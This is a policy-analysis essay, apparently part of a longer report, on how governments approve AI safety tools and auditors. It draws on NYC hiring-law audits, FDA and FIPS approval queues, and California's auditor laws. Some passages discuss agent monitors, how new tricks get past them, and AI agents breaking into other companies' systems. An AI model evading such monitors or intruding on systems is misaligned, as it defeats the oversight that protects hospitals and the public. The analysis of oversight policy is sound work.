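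These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers software only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same program and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to do one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

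Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that they had clients who paid for an audit and kept it private, even though the software fell under the law. In terms of the model, publishing an audit might increase an employer's liability, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue and no federal safe harbour protected employers that published one. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more.

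This may also explain why the published results looked so good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the first study were below 0.8, while auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but one would expect this pattern if they were.

Connecticut has chosen a middle course in a law that takes effect in October 2027. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that using hiring software won't be a defence against a discrimination claim, but that evidence of anti-bias testing can count when a claim is decided. This gives employers a reason to test without promising protection for a particular kind of test. How well it works will depend on whether judges and officials can tell a thorough test from a poor one.

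### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

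The data was a bigger problem. The law lets auditors use artificial "test data" when an employer has too few real records. Some audits used scores from a random-number function, which can't show how the software treats real applicants. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but audits with real data had problems too. Auditors could pool records from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

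The race or sex of some applicants was also missing from 83% of the audits, which can change the result a lot. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejects 20 people of unknown sex who are all women, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 if the applicants with missing data all belonged to the group in question and the software had rejected them. They thought this extreme case unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

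Companies still presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't influenced by "any biases". Another audit relied entirely on test data and displayed every result in green. One auditor said that tools had passed even when demographic data were missing for most applicants.

Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law lists, leaving out age and disability. This suggests that employers did only what the law required, although some may have tested further in private. The study doesn't show that the law made employers abandon better tests, because nobody knows what tests they would have run without it.

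### What the state's auditors found

The city's enforcement gave employers little reason to buy a better audit. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

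Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way employers published the results. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They also report that the city had access to technical experts in another department but rarely used them. The helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

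The city said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of the audits. But it refused to commit to investigating all the potential violations, or to set up a process for finding others before anyone complained. An applicant who never hears why the software rejected them is unlikely to complain, so many weak audits could still escape notice.

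### When the minimum applies to the wrong company

Local Law 144 also puts the duty on employers, although most rent the software from vendors that built and maintain it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why this can be a mistake. In the model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue, which is higher if the final product is safer.

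Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x units of safety pays x² million dollars. With no regulation, each company adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The final product has two units of safety, and each company makes a profit of $3 million.

Suppose a regulator requires the second company's product to have at least 1.8 units. The first company can stop spending on safety, because the second must reach the minimum anyway, and its profit rises to $3.6 million. The second company pays $3.24 million to add all 1.8 units and keeps $0.36 million, just enough to stay in business. The final product is less safe than it was without the rule.

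These numbers assume a fixed split of the revenue, but Laufer and colleagues find that the effect persists across a wide range of settings, including when the companies bargain over the split. The effect depends on the minimum being weak. A minimum of 2.5 units couldn't lower safety to 1.8, though in this example it would drive the second company out of business unless the first contributed.

The model treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure and enforce, which is far from the situation in New York, and it isn't evidence that vendors there cut their spending. But in the model, suitable minimum standards for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. For hiring software, that would mean requiring vendors to test their products before employers use them and requiring employers to test the software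 on their own applicants.

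## How long approval takes, and what happens when the tool changes

A safety tool can be ready years before most of the people who need it are using it. An approval regime can add to this delay, called uptake lag, at several points. Delay matters more for AI than for most products because the systems that need monitoring change every few months, and the monitoring tools have to keep up.

### Where the time goes

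Before an agent monitor can be certified, experts have to agree on a standard and validate the test, which means establishing that monitors with good scores work well in real use. The maker then has to wait for an assessor to become available and complete the assessment. A hospital buying the monitor also needs time for its budget, contract and security review. A new version may have to be assessed again.

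Some of these steps can run at the same time. If the hospital needs nine months to find the money, the certifier needs six to issue a certificate, and both start in January, a faster certifier wouldn't make the purchase happen any sooner.

New tools spread slowly even when nobody has to approve them. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and any developer can write one without permission. Five years later, most business leaders in DSIT's survey didn't know about model cards. Many of those leaders don't build models and had little reason to know, but people would also need time to learn about an agent monitor.

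The delay an approval regime causes is the difference between how long adoption takes with the regime and how long it would take without it. Suppose monitors would take four years to reach half of all hospitals without an approval regime, and five years with one. The regime has then added one year, even if certification took two. It could also speed up adoption, if buyers can rely on a certificate instead of doing a long investigation of their own. Most published figures cover only the time spent in the approval process, so they can exaggerate the delay a regime causes. But they also leave out tools whose makers never applied.

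### When applications outnumber reviews

A queue can become very long even if each review is quick. Suppose 45 new safety tools apply for approval each year and the approving body reviews 30. The backlog grows by 15 a year, so after three years 45 tools are waiting. At 30 reviews a year, a tool that joins the queue then will wait 18 months for its turn.

Eighteen months is a long time in AI. Researchers often track progress by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Anthropic both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. A company that designed its monitor for agents doing one-hour tasks would reach the front of the queue when agents were doing tasks that take a person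 nearly three working days.

The trend may not last. An agent that works for longer takes more actions, so a harmful action is easier to miss, though a longer task isn't necessarily harder to monitor.

Reviewing updates can make the wait much longer. If makers of approved tools also submit 20 new versions a year for review, the wait after three years would be three and a half years instead of 18 months.

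| Applications a year | Reviews a year | Waiting after three years | Wait for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 new tools | 30 | 45 | 18 months |
| 45 new tools and 5 updates | 30 | 60 | 2 years |
| 45 new tools and 20 updates | 30 | 105 | 3.5 years |
| 90 new tools | 30 | 180 | 6 years |

The number of new tools could also rise quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic published work on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that research how to make AI systems safe. This work is a reason to expect more candidate methods, but it is not enough to estimate how many an approving body should plan for. Many of them might be poor, because an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep whichever scores best on its own test. Reviewers would need a quick way to screen those out before a full assessment.

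Hiring more reviewers helps, but slowly. In the first example, raising the pace to 45 reviews a year would stop the backlog from growing but not reduce it, so each new applicant would still wait a year. Clearing the backlog in three years would take 60 reviews a year, double the original pace. After that, a quarter of the body's capacity would be idle, which is hard to justify in a public budget. An approving body that staffs only for the expected number of applications therefore can't clear the backlog left by a bad year.

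### Approving tests for drugs and chemicals

The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program may be the closest analogue to an approval regime for AI safety tests. Biomarkers are measurable signs in the body, such as a protein whose level in the blood rises with liver damage, and drug companies use them to tell whether a drug is helping or harming patients. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker for a stated purpose, any company can use it for that purpose in any drug programme. An approved test for agent monitors could work the same way.

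To get a biomarker qualified, applicants send the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the full evidence. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that the FDA had accepted 61 projects by July 2025 but had qualified only eight biomarkers. It qualified seven of them before a 2016 law established the current process, and it reviewed all eight under the older one. About half of the accepted projects hadn't got past the letter of intent.

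The FDA took a median of six months to review a letter, against a target of three, and 14 months to review a plan, against a target of seven. Setting targets doesn't seem to have helped. The FDA issued final guidance with the targets in November 2020, and the 12 letters that arrived afterwards took a median of 13.4 months to review, compared with 5.1 months for earlier letters.

But applicants took even longer to prepare their plans, submitting them a median of 32 months after the FDA's decision on the letter. The hardest cases were surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for the benefit a patient cares about, such as a shrinking tumour instead of a longer life. Plans for those took a median of 47 months, and none of these biomarkers had qualified. The same difficulty would arise with a test that uses staged sabotage to predict whether a monitor would catch real sabotage.

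These medians probably understate the time needed, because they cover only projects that completed the step. A company can also introduce a new biomarker in its application for a single drug, which is the more common route, so a short list of qualified biomarkers doesn't mean that drug companies have few new ones. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, and favour a dedicated programme for new measures of how patients respond to treatment.

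A sister programme covers measures of how patients feel and function, many of them questionnaires. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) found that 7 of the programme's 86 measures had qualified by October 2024. Reviews of the three stages took 3.6, 8.4 and 12.5 months on average, so a measure that passed every stage could expect to spend about two years in review. The FDA's targets add up to 19 months, so most of that delay would have remained even if the agency had met them all.

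In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a severe fatty liver disease. According to its maker, PathAI (2025), the tool qualified through the biomarker programme, and the European Medicines Agency had accepted it earlier that year. Experts often disagree about these biopsies, so there was no perfect answer to test the software against. The FDA (2025) reported that pathologists who used the tool matched an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it. Pathologists have to review each score and can reject it. An approver could use a similar comparison for software that judges whether an AI agent's action was harmful, since human reviewers will disagree about that too.

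Regulators of chemicals have had to decide when a laboratory test can replace an animal test. Companies used to test whether a chemical burns skin by putting it on rabbits. In 1998, the EU's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests endorsed EPISKIN, a laboratory-grown model of human skin, for the same purpose. The OECD, whose guidelines help get a test done in one country accepted in others, didn't adopt a guideline for tests of this type until 2004. For skin irritation, which is milder, the EU endorsement came in 2007 and the OECD guideline about three years later, in 2010. Regulators' experience with the first test may have sped up approval of the second, but two cases are too few to tell.

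Replacing an old test is also difficult because the old test is the obvious benchmark for the new one. If the rabbit test gave the right answer 80% of the time, a perfect replacement would agree with it only 80% of the time. A regulator that required 90% agreement would reject the perfect test and might accept one that made the same mistakes as the rabbit test. AI regulators could make this error if they judged new safety tests by how closely the results matched those of an approved one.

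### Europe's late AI standards

The delay in European AI law has come mainly from the first step, writing the standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards to support the AI Act. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that they wouldn't be ready until 2026.

A company that follows these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standards cover. It can also try to prove compliance in another way, but then it has to work out for itself what evidence the authorities will accept. Toolmakers also can't be sure that a certifier will accept their tools' results until a standard describes how to test a system's accuracy or robustness.

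The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to several causes, including limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest committees in the history of European standards. Some of the Act's requirements were also new, so the committee had no international work to adapt for them. More staff would ease the resource shortage but do little about the new requirements, because a committee can't agree on a test that researchers haven't developed yet.

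In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also reduced the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a small group could more easily favour the methods its members know or sell. But a standard that arrives after companies have chosen their methods may have little influence.

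After a standard is published, the European Commission will review it and only then list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. That listing gives companies the presumption of conformity.

The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The delay spares companies from complying before they know what the standards require, but it also removes a reason to buy safety tools now. A start-up that built a testing product for the original deadline of August 2026 may have to survive another 16 months before many of its customers need it, even though the Act never required anyone to approve that product.

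### A year in the queue for encryption software

Encryption has the most detailed public record of how long software waits for approval. US federal agencies that encrypt their data must use software or hardware encryption modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module. A joint American and Canadian programme then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

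The testing is fairly quick. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, an October 2025 presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) told developers that validation typically took about a year, including two to four months of testing. He attributed most of the remaining time to the queue. He estimated that about 15 people ran the programme, which had 236 modules in process and had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

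Individual records show the same pattern. The sec-certs project saves copies of the programme's public list. These copies show an Amazon module on the list for at least 377 days, 329 of them before its review began, and an Intel module for 341 days, 250 of them waiting for review. In both cases, the programme completed its review less than two months after sending its first comments to the laboratory.

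A change of standard made the backlog worse. From September 2021, the programme accepted applications for new certificates only under the latest version, FIPS 140-3. Only 19 modules had passed by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies with validation. Lawlor noted that all certificates under the older version would expire in September 2026. A supplier that wanted to keep its approval therefore had to go through the process again, even if its module hadn't changed.

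In 2024, the programme tried to shorten the queue by issuing two-year interim certificates. The testing laboratory atsec acknowledged in its *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that the certificates gave less assurance because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. NIST, which runs the American side of the programme, says the option greatly increased the number of applications it could process. Lawlor said the 2024 measures hadn't significantly shortened the process. Both could be right, because a programme can review more modules and still fall behind if enough new ones arrive.

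Waiting times seem to have improved since then. Lawlor reported that the programme hoped to have no queue by mid-2026, but it missed that target. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 295 modules in process on 28 June. NIST's *Modules in Process List* had fallen to 182 by 24 November. Of the 174 modules it displayed, only 12 were waiting for review, eight of them for less than a month. Most of the others were under review or at the stage where laboratories and reviewers resolve comments.

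The programme may have achieved this partly by checking less. Lawlor's presentation mentioned a plan to reduce the queue through "focused reviews" of some modules, including basic software. The published lists don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from focused reviews, or whether reviewers now miss more faults.

NIST also hopes to save time through automation. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the time needed for testing and validation is "often incompatible with industry requirements". They have sorted the programme's requirements by the kind of evidence needed, such as documents, source code or results from running the module. Their prototype identifies which requirements apply to a module and shows the laboratory what evidence is missing before anyone reviews the file.

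Agent monitors could benefit from the same approach. A computer could replay thousands of recorded agent sessions overnight and count how often the monitor missed a problem, but people would still have to decide whether those sessions resembled what agents do in a hospital. Automation would help less with audits and red-team exercises, where most of the work is judgement.

### A certified version or a patched one

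Approval can be slow even for software that keeps changing, such as the encryption module of Go, a widely used programming language. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that the module joined the list of modules in process in May 2025 and waited 200 days for review. Geomys, the company that maintains the module, reported in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that the module had entered review in early December but that the laboratory had heard nothing since.

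By then a newer version had shipped with the latest release of Go. The old version got its certificate in the spring, and Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced that the new one had just joined the list. Review of the new version began after about 80 days, a much shorter wait than for the old one, but the programme and the laboratory were still resolving comments in November. So customers that insisted on a certificate had to use the old version for most of 2026.

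Using the old version until the new one is approved can be dangerous if the old one has a known security flaw. Suppliers sometimes have to fix a flaw faster than anyone can retest the software. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. Federal rules require agencies to use validated encryption modules and to fix known flaws, but an agency may be unable to do both until the fix is validated.

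In January 2025, FedRAMP (2025) decided that cloud suppliers should generally choose the fix. Its policy lets a supplier follow a module's "update stream", installing the latest version whether or not it has passed validation. The supplier must be able to show that major new versions go to the validation programme within six months of release. It may keep the validated version if it has already blocked the flaw another way.

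FedRAMP's current rules, in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), treat updates of a validated module the same way as the module itself. FedRAMP requires a validated module or an update of one only at its highest certification level, and recommends it at the level below. In practice, approval now covers a line of versions from the same maker, where it used to cover a single version.

An approved agent monitor could present the same choice. Suppose agents in a hospital attempt 1,000 forbidden actions a year, and the certified version of the monitor stops 95% of them. Then a new trick appears that always gets past the monitor, and agents use it in 100 of the 1,000 attempts. The certified version now stops 855. An uncertified update stops 95 of the 100 attempts that use the trick, but it may be worse at stopping the other 900. It would still be the better choice unless it stopped fewer than 760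 of those, a fall from 95% to about 84%. Even a short test would probably reveal a fall that large, so the hospital could run one, install the update within days and leave the full assessment for later.

But if the new trick were rare, making up only 10 of the 1,000 attempts, the update would be worse once its success rate on the other 990 fell by just one percentage point. A short test couldn't reliably detect such a small change. A sensible rule would therefore let makers release urgent fixes immediately but require a more careful check for routine improvements.

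Encryption is also easier to retest after an update than a monitor is. A given input to an encryption algorithm usually has one correct output, so a computer can check every new release automatically, and NIST already offers a service that does this. A monitor has to classify new actions, so tests can only estimate the monitor's accuracy.

### Agreeing updates in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can get some updates approved before writing them by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

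For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and expect hospitals to buy new models of scanner. The company's plan could let it retrain the software on images from those scanners, as long as the new version found at least as many bleeds in a set of test scans as the approved version did. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because that is a new use.

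A change control plan for an agent monitor could let the maker add defences against new attacks at any time. Each update would have to pass a secret test with fixed limits on misses and false alarms, like the one in the hospital's tender. The maker would still need a new assessment before replacing the monitor's AI model or selling the monitor for a different kind of agent. In the queue example, plans that covered 15 of the 20 yearly updates would cut a newcomer's wait from three and a half years to two. FedRAMP's rules on changes to cloud services also spare suppliers many reviews, but they leave more to the supplier's judgement than a change control plan, which fixes the test in advance.

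If each new version of a monitor only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version's success rate, ten updates could reduce that rate from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every update with the version the approver examined.

Plans work best for changes that the maker can foresee. A device maker knows that new scanners are coming and roughly how their images will differ. The maker of a monitor can't predict what new attacks people will invent, so its plan would have to cover a broad category of changes and would be only as good as the test used to catch bad changes.

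### Tests that go out of date

Tests also go out of date, sometimes faster than the products they measure. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems meant to be a more reliable version of an existing test. AI companies soon used it widely to compare how well their models could write software. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July.

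OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping the first test. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

If a regulator had required a score of 90% on this test, the faulty checks could have led it to reject a model that solved every problem correctly and pass a weaker model that had memorised the expected answers.

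SWE-bench Verified measures ability, not safety, and OpenAI could drop it with a blog post because no law referred to it. Tests for safety tools can go out of date in similar ways. A company might train its filter on the attacks in a published test, and attackers might move on to methods that the test doesn't include. A regulator that had written such a test into its rules might need to hold a public consultation before removing it. Until the test was removed, developers would have to keep passing it, and buyers would keep trusting the results.

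Keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly would slow this down, but new cases can change how hard the test is. If a monitor scores 95% one year and 91% the next, the monitor may have got worse or the cases may have got harder. The approver can find out which by keeping a working copy of an older version of the monitor and running it on the new cases too.

A certificate can also outlast the test it is based on. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, while a FIPS 140 certificate normally lasts five years. A five-year certificate based on SWE-bench Verified and issued the day the test came out would have stayed valid for three and a half years after OpenAI stopped trusting the test.

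## Licensing the testers instead of the tools

A government that can't keep a list of approved tools up to date could instead approve the people who do the testing and let them choose their methods. If it licensed ten testing firms, each could replace an outdated test as soon as it found a better one, without waiting for a reviewer. But a mistaken licence can do more damage than a mistaken certificate, because it affects every system the firm tests.

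### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a version of this idea for AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who has since advised California. In their design, the government sets the outcomes that companies must reach, and companies that build or use AI must buy oversight from a private regulator, which can be a business or a non-profit. The government regulates these private regulators, which compete for customers.

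The government's control over outcomes separates this from self-regulation, in which companies decide for themselves what counts as safe. Clark and Hadfield favor a market because, they argue, governments work much more slowly than AI develops and have little money to spend on new ways of regulating it. They argue that private firms that could profit from better oversight would bring money and talent to the problem.

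Suppose a state decided that AI agents in hospitals must take no more than one seriously harmful action per 100,000 actions. One licensed verifier might stage attacks on each system before it goes live, and another might review a sample of real sessions throughout the year. Neither would need the state's permission to change its method. A verifier that found a cheaper way to show that a system met the limit could win customers from its rivals, so verifiers would have a reason to keep looking for better tests.

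But developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, and the state might find it hard to tell which one that was. Suppose a careful verifier and a lax one have 20 clients each. Each client of the careful verifier has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and each client of the lax one has a 3% chance. There would still be a 54% chance that none of the lax verifier's clients had a serious accident that year.

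The state would learn more by re-testing systems that the verifiers had passed. If the lax verifier had wrongly passed five of its 20 clients, an accurate re-test of five clients chosen at random would expose at least one mistake about 81% of the time, and a re-test of ten would do so about 98% of the time. However, the state would need its own skilled testers, and a shortage of them in government was one reason for using a market.

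Clark and Hadfield recognise that private regulators could end up serving the companies they oversee. They discuss two discouraging examples, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. They find more hope in the private bodies that certify the quality of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for lawyers.

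### What California has enacted

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary, higher status for some of them.

Under AB 1405, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A hospital that hires a firm to test its agent monitor for its own purposes would therefore probably not need a registered auditor.

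To register, auditors give the state their contact details, any certifications they hold, a short description of their services and a written procedure. The procedure has to name the standards they apply and the basis for any claims they make about accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam. The state publishes the information they submit with a notice that it isn't endorsing them. Registration is therefore weak evidence of skill, much like a reviewed declaration from a toolmaker.

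The duties that come with registration are more demanding. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, must keep records for ten years and must assign competent people to the audit. Their reports have to describe any important evidence they couldn't get, which should help readers tell a thorough audit from one based on a few documents. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

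AB 1405 could also bring approved methods back indirectly. Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. They can choose their own method for testing agent monitors, because that field has few settled standards. But once a standard becomes widely recognised, an auditor with a better method may have to follow the standard as well, or argue that it is no longer appropriate.

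SB 813 allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

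This comes close to approving the testers and letting them choose the methods. The law lists no approved methods and doesn't require an IVO to ask permission before changing one. An IVO must describe its methods in an annual report, along with any changes to the information it gave in its application. The agency could still add a stricter rule when it writes the detailed procedures.

An earlier version would have given the state a larger role in choosing standards. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new commission would have written minimum standards for AI systems and advanced ones that went beyond legal requirements. IVOs would have been "super-auditors" that could assess systems against the advanced standards. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs.

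The law also requires the agency, where practicable, to accept an earlier audit done for a similar purpose if it meets the requirements of SB 813, so that companies don't pay for the same work twice. A law firm writing on Mondaq notes that acceptance isn't automatic, because someone has to check what the earlier audit left out. The firm mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of work that might count, though that standard covers only a company's management.

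### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, so demand may depend partly on whether an audit helps in a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The original bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when the injury happened, though the injured person could still have tried to prove otherwise. This strong safe harbour would have given developers a good reason to look for the certifier most likely to pass them.

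The final wording is weaker, and its effect is harder to predict. The law firm admits its exact meaning is unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. If they do, some developers may buy audits that reduce their liability without making their systems safer, just as a safe harbour can create demand for a useless monitor.

An audit could also count against the developer. Reports under AB 1405 must describe each deficiency the auditor found and, where appropriate, how to fix it. If the developer ignored a warning about a fault that later injured someone, the victim's lawyers would want to use the report in court. This gives developers a reason to fix the problems an audit finds, but it may also discourage some from ordering one. Some employers in New York City kept their hiring audits private, possibly for a similar reason.

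### When the rules take effect

The two laws gave the state until January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and until January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought both deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The criteria are now due by 1 May 2027 and the register by 1 December 2027.

The law firm's note gives the register's deadline as May 2027 in one place and December 2027 in another, but in the order, the May date applies only to the IVO criteria. The order doesn't change the date on which unregistered audits become illegal, so auditors will have about 13 months when they can register before they have to.

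It will take longer to learn how well the system works. IVOs don't have to report to the legislature until at least 12 months after the state designates them. Even if the state designates the first IVO as soon as the criteria are ready, lawmakers may not see a report until the middle of 2028.

### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger rules, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with help from four outside experts, including Hadfield.

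The report recommends making independent verification compulsory. According to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, from training a model to releasing it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests the state consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting them hire their own.

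These changes would bring California much closer to a regulatory market. The state currently approves verifiers, but nobody has to hire them and the state hasn't set the outcomes they should check. The baseline standards could leave room for new methods, depending on how the state wrote them.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous systems, but CalMatters doesn't report a similar promise on licensing auditors.

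One of the report's recommendations, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, could work against the others. The surcharge would fund a public computing service. At 10%, it would raise the cost of a $2 million audit to $2.2 million. A developer required to have an audit would still buy one, but the surcharge would give it a reason to order the smallest audit the law allowed.

### Illinois and Britain

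Illinois has instead started by requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of the most advanced AI models. California legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53, an earlier AI safety law, to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

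Requiring developers to buy audits gives testing firms the steady income they need to hire and train people. But AI systems can change a lot between annual audits. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A tester might therefore spend most of the year vouching for a model that the developer has already replaced.

The UK government has so far taken a voluntary approach focused on individual testers. Its 2025 roadmap put certifying professionals ahead of certifying processes or accrediting firms, because officials thought the market was too immature for the other two. A body can't certify a testing process until experts agree on what a good process looks like, and UKAS can't judge a firm's competence without a standard. Certifying testers also requires some agreement, but mainly about what they should know and how they should behave.

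When testers are licensed instead of tools, a qualified person can try a new test without getting it approved separately, and a small firm could prove its competence by hiring two or three qualified people. But a qualification doesn't give a tester access to a client's systems, and a certified evaluator with only an ordinary user's access would learn little more than an uncertified one.

Progress has been slow. The roadmap included a fund for new assurance methods and a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills testers need. The consortium launched in June 2026, so a professional certificate probably won't be available soon.

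Agreeing on what the profession is could also take a while. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the people who carry out New York City's hiring audits, conducted with help from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It found wide disagreement among the 16 experts and practitioners interviewed over who counts as a legitimate auditor. It also identified four auditor roles, each with its own services. A single qualification might suit one role and be useless for another.

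The interviews also showed that professional skill had limits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and hiring software vendors. The city's law required an independent auditor but did not clearly define one, so auditors and their clients largely worked out the definition between them.

| Arrangement | What it asks of testers | Must developers buy an audit? | Position in late November 2026 |
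|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Register and follow rules on independence and reporting | No | Law, with the register due by December 2027 |
| California's SB 813 | Meet the state's criteria to become an IVO | No | Law, with the criteria due by May 2027 |
| California's November proposals | Hold a licence that the state can revoke | Yes | Recommendations only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Be independent of the developer | Yes, every year for the most advanced models | Passed by the legislature |
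| UK roadmap | Earn a professional certificate, once one exists | No | Consortium working on the foundations |

### Too few testers

Any of these arrangements could fail because there aren't enough good testers. Few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and those that can are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of them, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. AI companies turned to them after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to have outside evaluators work inside their offices.

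The number of testers needed depends heavily on how often audits take place. Suppose ten developers each need an audit that takes six people four months. Auditing each developer once a year would require 20 full-time testers. If each developer released a major model every three months and the law required an audit of every release, 80 would be needed. They would also have to finish each audit before the next model came out, which would be impossible if an audit took four months.

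The state could lower its standards to get more testers, but it might get audits as uninformative as some of those in New York City. Higher standards would prevent some of these poor audits but worsen the shortage of testers, at least for the first few years.

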